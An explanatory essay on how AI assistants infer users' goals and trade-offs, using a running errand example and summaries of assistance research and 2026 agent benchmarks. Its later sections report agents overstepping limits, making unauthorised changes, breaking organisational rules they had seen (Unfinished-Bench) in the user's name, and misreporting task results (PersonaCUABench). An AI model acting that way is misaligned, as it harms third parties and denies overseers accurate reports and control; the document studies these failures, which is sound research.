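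That assumption can easily fail. Ana may have paused to answer a message, or because she had never thought about the detour before. She may also choose more quickly between familiar routes than between errands, even if the differences in utility are equal. An observer would need to see her make several decisions of each kind before using a pause to measure how much she wants the bread. A standard goal recogniser could not use the pause, because it receives the order of her actions but not the time between them.

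## Helping someone whose goals conflict

Suppose Ana has one errand and cares only about finishing it soon, and an assistant knows how long every walk takes. The assistant then needs to know only which errand it is. If it isn't sure, it can use a goal recogniser's probabilities.

### When the goal is enough

Say the assistant can unlock one of two gates. One shortens Ana's walk to the pharmacy by 4 minutes, and the other shortens her walk to the bakery by 6. There is a 70% chance that she is going to the pharmacy and a 30% chance that she is going to the bakery. On average, the pharmacy gate saves her 2.8 minutes and the bakery gate saves her 1.8, so the assistant should unlock the pharmacy gate.

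Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, give the general rule. For each possible action a in state s, after observations O, the assistant computes

H(s, a, O) = Σ Q_g(s, a) · P(g | O), summing over the candidate goals g,

where Q_g(s, a) is the expected cost of taking the action if the goal is g and the assistant helps as well as it can afterwards. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. The rule treats all uncertainty about the goal as if it will disappear after one step, so it gives no credit to actions that would reveal the goal.

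They tested this with 12 graduate students in a game on a grid of 49 squares. Each square had four doors, and a player had to open one to move on. The game assigned the player something to fetch, such as wood, food or gold, and after each move the assistant opened a door it predicted the player would need. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%, compared with the fewest the players would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%.

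The only penalty in this game was one point for each door the player had to open. The model left out the value of gold or wood, but this doesn't matter because the value of the goal cancels here, as it does in recognition. If the pharmacy errand is worth 30 minutes to Ana and the bakery errand 10, the expected value of unlocking either gate rises by the same 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 minutes, so the pharmacy gate is still better. This holds as long as Ana completes her errand whichever gate the assistant unlocks.

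In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that infers a person's goal from their words as well as their actions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for both of them, acts on it, and mentions parts of it aloud. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each plan. In 30 puzzles, a player wanted one of four gems behind locked doors and gave a single instruction, such as a request for "the red key" when there were several. On average, the assistant gave the right gem a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67. An assistant that used only the actions needed plans 1.68 times as long.

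This assistant also minimises expected cost. All goals start with equal probability, and a goal is a set of final states with no value attached. The home assistant in *NOPA* (2023) does get a reward for success, equal to the probability that the goal is met minus the cost of the assistant's action. But success counts as 1 for every goal, so laying the table justifies as much effort as any other task.

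### Two errands and 15 minutes

Ana now needs both medicine and bread and has only 15 minutes. The pharmacy takes 10 minutes, the bakery takes 15, and both together take 22. Her assistant has seen only her first trip, when she did both errands, and has correctly inferred that she wants to do both again. That trip fits the weights (8, 100) and (100, 14), with the pharmacy's value first. The table shows the net benefit and the regret of each choice:

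| Choice | Net benefit, (8, 100) | Regret, (8, 100) | Net benefit, (100, 14) | Regret, (100, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | −2 | 87 | 90 | 0 |
| Bakery | 85 | 0 | −1 | 91 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 85 | 0 | 90 |

If the weights are (8, 100), sending her to the pharmacy loses her the equivalent of 87 minutes. If they are (100, 14), sending her to the bakery loses her the equivalent of 91 minutes. Plan recognition recovers the same goal, "both errands", in either case.

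The rules above don't help because no action can complete both errands, so the expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite whatever the assistant does. With *NOPA*'s reward, every action has a zero chance of success, so the best choice is to do nothing, which has the lowest cost. A designer could avoid this by splitting the goal and giving one point for each errand. The two shops would then tie on points, and the assistant would favor the pharmacy because it is closer.

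An assistant with a probability for each pair of weights can do better. If the two pairs were equally likely before the first trip, the recognition formula with β = 0.1 now gives (100, 14) a probability of 51%. The pharmacy then has the higher average net benefit, by about 4 minutes. But if (100, 14) had started at 45%, the bakery would have the higher average. The choice therefore depends on the assistant's prior, and Ana loses about 90 minutes if the assistant chooses wrongly.

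If her values haven't changed, her trip on the day of the roadworks would settle the conflict in favour of the pharmacy. Without such evidence, an assistant might look for a policy that does not depend on the weights she gives her goals.

### Acting only when no goal loses

A cautious assistant could act only when one option is at least as good as the alternatives for every goal. Decision theorists call this dominance. If Ana had 30 minutes, the assistant could tell her to visit the pharmacy first, because she would finish the same errands five minutes sooner. In the game with the doors, the player faced no extra penalty for opening a wrong door, so opening a door was never worse than waiting.

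With 15 minutes, no option dominates. Ana can do an errand at each shop that she can't do at the other, and staying at home saves time. The assistant would therefore do nothing, and if Ana is relying on it for a plan, she loses 85 or 90 minutes' worth of value. The policy's designer has accepted this loss to avoid the risk of choosing the wrong shop.

Dominance also holds only for the listed goals. If the bread sells out early, Ana may want to visit the bakery first even though it takes longer, and the assistant's seemingly safe advice about the order would be wrong.

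### Minimising the worst case

Another policy is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With only the two pairs of weights in the table, that is the pharmacy, whose largest regret is 87, compared with 91 and 90 for the other options. But Ana's first trip set only lower limits on her weights (7 minutes for the pharmacy, 12 for the bakery and 22 for the two together). Without upper limits, each option's largest possible regret is infinite.

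The designer therefore has to choose the limits. Here are the worst-case regrets for three choices:

| Highest value allowed (pharmacy, bakery) | Go to the pharmacy | Go to the bakery | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 48 | 53 | 50 |
| 60, 65 | 53 | 53 | 50 |
| 60, 70 | 58 | 53 | 55 |

The first figure, for example, comes from the case where the pharmacy errand is worth 7 and the bakery errand is worth 60. The net benefit is then −3 for going to the pharmacy and 45 for going to the bakery, a difference of 48.

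With equal limits, the policy sends Ana to the pharmacy. Raising the bakery's limit by 5 minutes keeps her at home, and raising it by 10 sends her to the bakery. Nothing she has done supports one row over another. The designer can use the policy without knowing how much the bread is worth to her, but the result depends just as heavily on how much the designer thinks it could be worth.

Fern and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is limited in a simpler setting. The assistant offers help before each of the person's actions, and the person accepts whenever the help suits their goal. The assistant always makes the offer that suits the most remaining goals, so each refusal rules out at least half of them. With eight equally likely goals, the person refuses at most three offers.

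Regret in this result is the number of refused offers. Each refusal counts the same, whether the person was hurrying to a hospital or looking for a snack, and in the model an unsuitable offer is assumed to do no harm. That assumption fails if Ana is sent to the wrong shop, because she can't get the 15 minutes back.

### Keeping options open

If the assistant can't tell which goal matters more, it can try not to rule either out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which a player asks for "the red door" when there are two, only one of which leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Their assistant averages costs over the two goals and opens that door. This is a compromise, because the best plans for the two gems call for different doors.

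Suppose Ana has 16 minutes and can walk through a square that is 4 minutes from home, 8 from the pharmacy and 12 from the bakery. Going through the square leaves both errands possible for another 4 minutes, but adds 2 minutes to the trip if she ends up at the pharmacy and 1 minute if she ends up at the bakery. The detour is worthwhile if she is waiting for a message about whether her prescription is ready. If no news can arrive, or if the errands are worth about the same to her, the detour only lengthens her walk. To judge whether it is worthwhile, the assistant needs to know how much she would lose by choosing the wrong shop, which again depends on her weights.

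The walk to the bakery would take all of Ana's 15 minutes, so she has to leave now to get there. She can still reach the pharmacy if she leaves within five minutes. An assistant that waits for more evidence is therefore in effect choosing the pharmacy.

Designers sometimes protect a person's options by forbidding the assistant from taking irreversible actions. In a second game by Fern and colleagues, an assistant helped people cook. It could do almost everything they could, but it was not allowed to pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. The rule prevents spoiled dishes but leaves all the pouring to the cook.

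### When the goal is out of reach

Ana may also want something that has become impossible without her knowing it. Suppose she is walking to the pharmacy, and the assistant knows that it has closed early but she doesn't.

A standard recogniser can misread this situation badly, ruling out her real goal when she needs help with it. No plan in the assistant's model completes the pharmacy errand, so the recogniser eliminates that goal. The only explanation left is that she is going to the bakery by an odd route.

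*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to methods that assume goals are always achievable. Its method assumes that people plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the gem, because someone who plans only a few steps ahead could easily make that mistake.

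Once the assistant knows that Ana wants to go to the pharmacy, it still has to find her next best option. If another pharmacy is 25 minutes from home, she should go there only if the medicine is worth at least 25 minutes to her. Otherwise she might prefer to buy bread or stay at home. The assistant cannot rank these alternatives from the goal "pharmacy errand done" alone.

*AcCoRD* (2026) tests whether a language-model agent that cannot satisfy all of a user's preferences can find out which ones the user is flexible about. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users rated how well agents had met their requests. They were dissatisfied with some tasks that the agent had completed, and they thought some failed tasks were finished, partly because the agent had misreported the result. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent found a good fallback.

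### Breaking a preference nobody mentioned

The quickest way to achieve a goal may break a soft constraint. An assistant given only Ana's goal and the walking times will send her to the pharmacy by the busy road, because the park route takes 3 minutes longer. This is a mistake if avoiding the road is worth more than 3 minutes to her, but she gets her medicine either way, so a test that checks only whether she achieved her goal would record a success.

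In 2026, several groups published tests that also check whether an agent accounts for what the user left unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 language models control of a simulated iPhone in 205 scenarios. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, sharing the colleague's earphones, one each. Connecting the earphones takes two commands, but the phone is set to play stereo sound with most of the volume on one side. Unless the agent also changes those settings, the two listeners will not hear the same thing.

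The agents could not ask questions, but they could find the relevant facts on the phone. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios in which at least one leading model had failed, so this figure does not measure how often agents fail at ordinary requests. Agents sometimes failed because they acted without checking the calendar or the current settings.

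*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carrying out a task from carrying it out as the user wanted. It gave seven agents a record of 3,051 past events on a fictional user's phone and 130 incomplete requests, such as one to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The record shows which restaurant that is but not the time or the number of guests. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It made the right choice for 76.3% of the details it could infer from the record and 51.3% of those it could learn only from the user.

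Results from web and shopping agents also suggest that the missing information is a large part of the difficulty. In *AdaptArena* (2026), web agents completed 7% to 9% of incomplete requests when they knew nothing about the user. The best result rose to 68% when agents had the user's full profile, and to 83% when they had only the one preference that mattered for the task. *EComAgentBench* (2026) found that the average accuracy of seven shopping agents fell from 51.8% to 27.2% as the number of implied requirements rose from at most one to three or more. Adding requirements the user had stated did not have this effect.

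An agent can also do more than the user authorised. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent sends the reply but also comments on an internal ticket about the same outage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also made a change that was not on the list.

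Much of that 12.8% comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything and the test automatically counts the goal as met. Without these requests, the share is 4.1%. Success rates did not predict the number of unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of all runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The test measures whether the user permitted a change, not whether it did harm, and some users would have welcomed the extra comment on the ticket.

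Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, used 110 harmless requests with a hidden way to go wrong. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting with an employee about a formal improvement plan. The agent has to book it without revealing the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read. Each of four models tried every task five times. These are the shares of tasks in which all five attempts avoided harm:

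| Model | Safe in all five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

Stopping to ask the user counted as safe. The researchers chose tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these numbers too come from hard cases. For each model, between 41% and 50% of the failed tasks involved a restriction that the agent had found in the company's records but did not follow. Neither better goal recognition nor a more thorough search would have prevented those failures. The researchers also note that their standard of harm reflects the norms of its reviewers, mostly researchers and engineers working in the United States.

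All of these scores record each preference as either met or missed. They could show that an agent ignored Ana's dislike of the busy road, but not whether it knew that she would accept a 5-minute detour and refuse a 20-minute one.

### Limiting side effects

If an assistant can't know all of someone's preferences, it could try to change as little as possible beyond what the goal requires. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, do this with soft goals. They define a side effect as any fact that the plan leaves changed when the change was not part of the goal. To minimise side effects, they make it a soft goal to leave each such fact as it was, give each soft goal a value of 1, and set the cost of every action to zero. Keyder and Geffner's rewriting then turns the problem into one an ordinary planner can solve.

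We can apply this to Ana's five facts. If the goal is to have the pharmacy errand done, walking straight there has two side effects: she is no longer at home, and she is at the pharmacy. Going through the bakery adds a third, because the bakery errand is also done. The method therefore selects the direct walk. Ana might have been pleased to have the bread, but the method counts it as a side effect, just as it would count a broken vase.

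Valuing every change equally is still a choice of weights. If the model has one fact for whether a vase is intact and one for the position of each of 20 cups, moving two cups counts as worse than breaking the vase. Klassen and McIlraith suggest giving some changes more weight, but then someone has to supply the weights. The planner also can't protect a vase that isn't in the model.

The method does not penalize longer plans, so it would accept a very long one to avoid one small change. It also counts only changes that remain in the final state. Someone who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and locks it on returning has caused no side effect by this definition, although a burglar may have come in. Klassen and McIlraith define a stricter version that adds up the changes after every step, but leave computing such plans to later work.

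### When the goal gets in someone else's way

An assistant's changes matter most when others depend on what it changes. Klassen and McIlraith describe a robot truck driving to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, but it would have to clean four to keep all three goals achievable.

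The planner keeps as many of the other agents' goals achievable as it can, which is two in this example. The truck can keep both the tree and the wood within the beaver's reach, or it can keep the tree within the beaver's reach and the fountain within the raccoon's. The planner ranks these plans equally, although the first leaves the raccoon unable to achieve any of its goals.

They also consider agents that follow a fixed path and won't look for another. The second plan blocks the raccoon's usual path to the fountain, so the planner now chooses the first, and the beaver keeps both of its goals. A further version maximises the probability that whoever acts next can still achieve their goal. Under that rule, a neighbour's rare trip to hospital would count for less than another neighbour's daily trip to the shops.

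Each version counts every goal, plan or likely goal equally, regardless of how much the animals want it. An hour's delay to someone's errand does not count at all if the errand is still possible. Using minutes as weights would not fully solve the problem, since a minute may be worth more to the beaver than to the raccoon.

In offices, people often protect their interests with rules, such as a required signature. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they can't finish a user's task without breaking such a rule. In its 97 scenarios, finishing the task would mean, for example, stopping another team's running job, emailing customers who have opted out, or making a payment that lacks a second signature. The user has no authority to waive the rule, however much they want the task done. The agent should do what it can, then stop and report back.

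Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared. In one version the user stated it in the request, and in another it stood in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with and without persistence, which meant telling the agent to see the task through and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Averaged over 12 open models, the agents broke the rule in these shares of runs:

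| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models differed enormously. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations with persistence where the rule was in a document, it had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had another language model examine a sample of 98 of these runs, and in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Across all the sampled violations with persistence, the agents' most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal, which they cited in 83% of cases. They had identified the goal correctly and treated it as more important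 than someone else's rule. The people who could have granted an exception were away, and the agents had no way to ask them.

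## Asking for the missing trade-offs

Ana's assistant knows that she wants to do both errands and has only 15 minutes, but it can't tell from her first trip whether her weights are (8, 100) or (100, 14), with the pharmacy's value first. It could find out which shop to send her to by asking one question, but it should first work out whether the answer is worth interrupting her for.

### What a question is worth

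Suppose the two pairs of weights are equally likely. These are the net benefits of guessing and of asking, in minutes:

| Policy | If the weights are (8, 100) | If the weights are (100, 14) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pharmacy | −2 | 90 | 44 |
| Go to the bakery | 85 | −1 | 42 |
| Ask, then go to the better shop | 85 | 90 | 87.5 |

The best guess is the pharmacy, with an average of 44. A reliable answer raises the average to 87.5, so it is worth 43.5 minutes to Ana, and the assistant should ask if answering costs her less than that. Decision theorists call this amount the value of perfect information. For actions a and possible weights w, it is

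V = E[max U(a, w)] − max E[U(a, w)],

where E is the average over the possible weights and "max" picks the best action. In the first term the assistant learns the weights before it chooses, and in the second it has to choose first. The value also equals the average regret of the best guess. Going to the pharmacy costs Ana 87 minutes in half the cases and nothing in the other half, which again gives 43.5.

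The more confident the assistant already is, the less it gains by asking. If (100, 14) has a probability of 90%, the answer is worth 8.7 minutes, and at 99% it is worth less than one minute. An unreliable answer is also worth less. If Ana misunderstands the question one time in ten and names the wrong shop, the value at even odds drops from 43.5 to 34.6 minutes.

The assistant must also ask before Ana's 15 minutes start, because she has to leave at once to reach the bakery and a later answer would change nothing. If she has 16 minutes and takes the route through the square, the assistant can ask on the way, and an answer worth 43.5 justifies the extra minute or two of walking.

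Other questions are not worth asking. When the assistant could unlock only one of two gates, its best guess saved Ana 2.8 minutes on average. If it knew where she was going, it would save her an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 minutes. Asking would therefore save her another 1.8 minutes on average, so if she dislikes an interruption as much as 2 minutes of walking, the assistant should guess instead.

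The usefulness of Ana's answer also depends on the question. If the assistant asks for her goal, she will say "both errands" whichever weights she has, so it learns nothing about them. "Which errand matters more to you?" distinguishes the weights (8, 100) from (100, 14), but it can mislead when the weights are close. If the pharmacy errand is worth 20 minutes to her and the bakery errand 23, she will truthfully say "the bakery", although the pharmacy has the higher net benefit (10 against 8) because it is closer. The assistant would do better to describe both trips, with their walking times, and ask which she would rather make.

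### Showing which wishes exclude each other

That advice assumes that the assistant can list the plans worth comparing. With a dozen wishes there may be thousands of combinations, and few people could say in advance how they would rank them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, by Rebecca Eifler and Jörg Hoffmann, describes a tool that lets the user work toward a decision in rounds:

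1. The user picks the wishes that the next plan must satisfy.
2. The planner finds a plan within the budget. The tool lists which of the other wishes the plan happens to satisfy and which it misses.
3. The user can ask why the plan misses a particular wish.
4. The tool answers with the wishes the user would have to give up to get it, and the user changes the selection.

To prepare the answers, the tool computes every minimal unsolvable subset, which is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan can satisfy the rest if the user drops any one. In a delivery problem with two trucks and limited fuel, a user might ask why the red truck does not avoid the road between the café and the packing station. The answer is that if it did, packages 0 and 2 could not travel in the same truck.

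Suppose Ana has 24 minutes and wants to do the pharmacy errand, do the bakery errand, and avoid crossing the busy road on the way to the pharmacy. She can have any two of these, but not all three, because both errands take 22 minutes by the road and 25 through the park. The three together therefore form a minimal unsolvable subset. If she asks why the plan crosses the road, she learns that avoiding it would mean giving up one of the errands. She can then decide which of the three she minds losing least, without putting a number on any of them.

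She has to supply the wishes, though. She can add new ones as she goes, but a wish she never enters will not show up in any conflict.

Eifler and Hoffmann tried the tool on six planning researchers from their own group, in the delivery problem with the two trucks. Only three of them could ask questions. The tool is meant for people whose preferences do not fit into a utility function, but these participants had no preferences about which packages arrived. Eifler and Hoffmann therefore gave each wish a value from 1 to 3 and asked everyone to maximise the total, which they admit contradicts their assumption.

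The three participants who could ask questions each reached a total of 9 out of 14, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the other three, one gave up after five rounds, and the remaining two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5. With only six participants, this is little more than a check that the tool works.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They collected 100 runs from online crowd workers in each of three domains, half with explanations and half without. They again assigned values to the wishes, and this time paid a bonus that grew with the total.

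| Domain | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The parent's afternoon included driving a child to a music school and shopping before the shops closed. In the rover domain, people who had used the tool before did better than newcomers, so the number of conflicts people had to take in may partly explain the lack of a clear effect. Participants rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three domains.

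Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question but applied no matching test of effort to the other group, which probably makes the explanations look more effective than they were. The larger difficulty, also present in the pilot, is that once every wish has a fixed value, existing algorithms can find the best plan without the user's help, as the researchers note. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people see which wishes conflict, but it can't show whether they help people find out what they want, because the participants were given their preferences as a list of numbers.

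### When people relax their own rules

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) come closer to studying preferences that people form for themselves. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, they asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot that carries material around a simulated factory. Participants drew the rules on a map as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They could draw as few or as many as they liked, and each drew between 10 and 38.

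The system first planned routes that obeyed every rule. It then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes, with each route's duration and the rules it broke, and asked which was better. It gave each rule a weight, the time saving that would justify breaking it. If a participant accepts a route that saves 20 seconds by ignoring a slow zone, the weight of that zone is at most 20 seconds, and if they refuse, it is at least 20. Ana's walks gave bounds of the same kind, but the observer had to wait for roadworks before she refused anything, whereas this system could offer the choice itself.

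All but one participant accepted at least one route that departed from their own rules. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of the comparisons, and for 62% of the delivery tasks they rejected the route that followed their rules at least once. Obeying the rules initially made the robot's trips 1.81 times as long as they would have been without any rules. After the comparisons, the trips were 1.55 times as long.

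Wilde and colleagues conclude that people did not realise what trade-offs their rules involved. Consistent with this, newcomers who had drawn more rules were more likely to accept exceptions. This link disappeared among people who had used the system before, presumably because they understood the trade-offs better when they drew their rules.

The 44% figure does not carry over to other settings. The system looked for alternatives that could save a lot of time, and the screen showed how long every route took, which may have made time seem more important than it would in a factory. No real pedestrians were at risk, and a safety officer who had drawn the same slow zone might have refused every offer.

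Still, the study gives a reason not to take stated constraints at face value. Suppose Ana tells her assistant never to send her across the busy road. She may mean it absolutely, or she may be thinking only of the usual 3-minute detour through the park. The assistant can't tell which from her instruction alone. To find out, it would have to offer her the road as a way to avoid a longer detour.

### Preferences that surface during a conversation

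The robot's users at least knew that they cared about slow zones. Sometimes a person does not have a preference until something brings it up. *AcCoRD* tests how language-model agents cope with this, in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings. Another language model plays the user and follows fixed rules about when to reveal each of four kinds of preference:

- The user has a firm preference but doesn't mention it, such as a shoe size, and reveals it only when the agent asks.
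- The user would like something but will settle for less, and admits this only when the agent reports difficulty.
- The user wants something that is unavailable, and names a second choice only after learning that.
- The user forms the preference on hearing about an option. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them as soon as the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

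The researchers tested five models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and it satisfied every preference in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. The next table gives its average score for each kind of preference in the tasks it completed, where 1 means that it always satisfied them:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
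| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, with a second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed during the conversation | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. The score at the bottom left is low because the agent cannot ask the runner about a preference for carbon-fibre plates that the runner doesn't have yet. It has to guess which features might matter and mention them. The simulated user responded only if the agent named the exact feature, while a real customer might have volunteered more.

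The agents said little to the user. In shopping tasks with about five preferences each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent an average of 2.2 messages. The researchers then prompted the agents to state before every step whether they had an uncertainty to raise. On the travel tasks, this increased Claude's messages from 4.5 to 7.5, but its share of perfect results fell from 21% to 19%. Llama 3.1, the weakest model, asked so much that it ran out of turns, and its completion rate fell from 96% to 23%. Asking more often did not help these agents, which suggests that they were poor at choosing what to ask.

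The office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had a related problem, since they sometimes acted on ambiguous requests without asking at all.

### Whether intentions and questions are enough

These studies bear on a disagreement about what an assistant needs to know. On one view, it needs to know only what Ana is trying to do. It doesn't need a model of her trade-offs, because it can ask her to decide when it runs into a conflict.

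A well-known definition of alignment supports this view. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Paul Christiano described "intent alignment" as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". "Intent" here refers to the assistant's intent rather than Ana's. An assistant that sent her to the wrong shop by mistake would still be aligned in this sense if it was trying to do what she wanted. The definition therefore doesn't require the assistant to know her weights, but an assistant that was trying to do what she wanted would have a reason to ask when it was unsure.

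An assistant has good reason to ask Ana what she wants rather than infer it from her walks. She is the authority on what she wants, and an inferred model may be badly wrong because even her complete record fits many different weights. She may also have no settled weights until she faces the choice, as Simon's account of thresholds suggests and the runner's shoes illustrate. In that case, an assistant that relied on its model would be deciding for her.

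The opposing view is that an assistant cannot ask well without a model of trade-offs. The question about the two shops was worth 43.5 minutes and the question about the gates 1.8, and both figures came from estimates of what Ana would gain or lose. Without such estimates, an assistant would have no reason to ask about the shops but not the gates. It also couldn't ask about everything, because a travel task in *AcCoRD* has about 11 preferences, which makes 55 pairs that might conflict, and the agents had 20 turns. An assistant must also notice a conflict before it can ask the user to resolve it. If it doesn't suspect that Ana dislikes the busy road, it will see no conflict in sending her across it.

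Defenders of the first view can reply that a simple rule would usually be enough to decide when to ask. For example, the assistant could ask whenever two of Ana's known goals exclude each other and she could not undo the choice. That rule uses no weights, and it would have made the assistant ask about the shops. It would also produce some pointless questions, but each would take only a few seconds, while a wrong errand can waste an hour and a half of Ana's time. Mistakes in decisions too small to ask about do little harm by definition.

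The reply about small decisions is weaker than it looks, because the assistant's estimate that little is at stake is itself a claim about Ana's preferences. Crossing the busy road to save 3 minutes is not a small decision for someone who was once hit by a car there. Small mistakes also add up if they have the same cause. If the assistant undervalues quiet streets and chooses 20 routes a month for her, each 2 minutes worse than it should be, she loses 40 minutes a month even though no single choice seemed worth discussing.

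Another reply is that one question can cover many small cases. The assistant could ask Ana once how long a detour she would accept to avoid the road. Wilde and colleagues used their 20 comparisons this way to improve routes between places they had not asked about. But if the assistant remembers her answer and applies it to new routes, it has a penalty for crossing the road, which is a model of a trade-off. Christiano's position allows for such a model. He expects an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask by considering how important the choice is to the person, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. The first and last of these are facts about the person's preferences.

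So the assistant needs some model, but a much cruder one than it would need to choose for Ana. Let p be the probability that her weights are (100, 14). Without asking, the assistant should send her to the pharmacy if p is above 49% and to the bakery if it is below, so a small error in p can put her in the wrong shop. Suppose instead that it can ask, and that answering takes her one minute. The answer is worth 91p minutes when p is below 49% and 87(1 − p) minutes when it is above, so asking is worthwhile for any p between about 1% and 99%. Even if the gains and losses from the choice of shop were a tenth as large, the range would be 11% to 89%. The assistant can therefore be very unsure of her weights and still be right to ask, as long as it has a rough idea of how much is at stake.

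OpenAI's guidance for its models takes a position between the two views. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. Because instructions don't cover every situation, OpenAI also wants models to understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend and prefer.

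*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI passage that deals most directly with the dispute. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the user's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

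For Ana, this would mean that the assistant can use its guess about her weights to decide whether to ask her about the two shops, but must then follow her answer even if it differs from the guess. The passage is less helpful when she can't be reached and the assistant has to pick a shop. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the new document, arguing that in many of its examples several principles already lead to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
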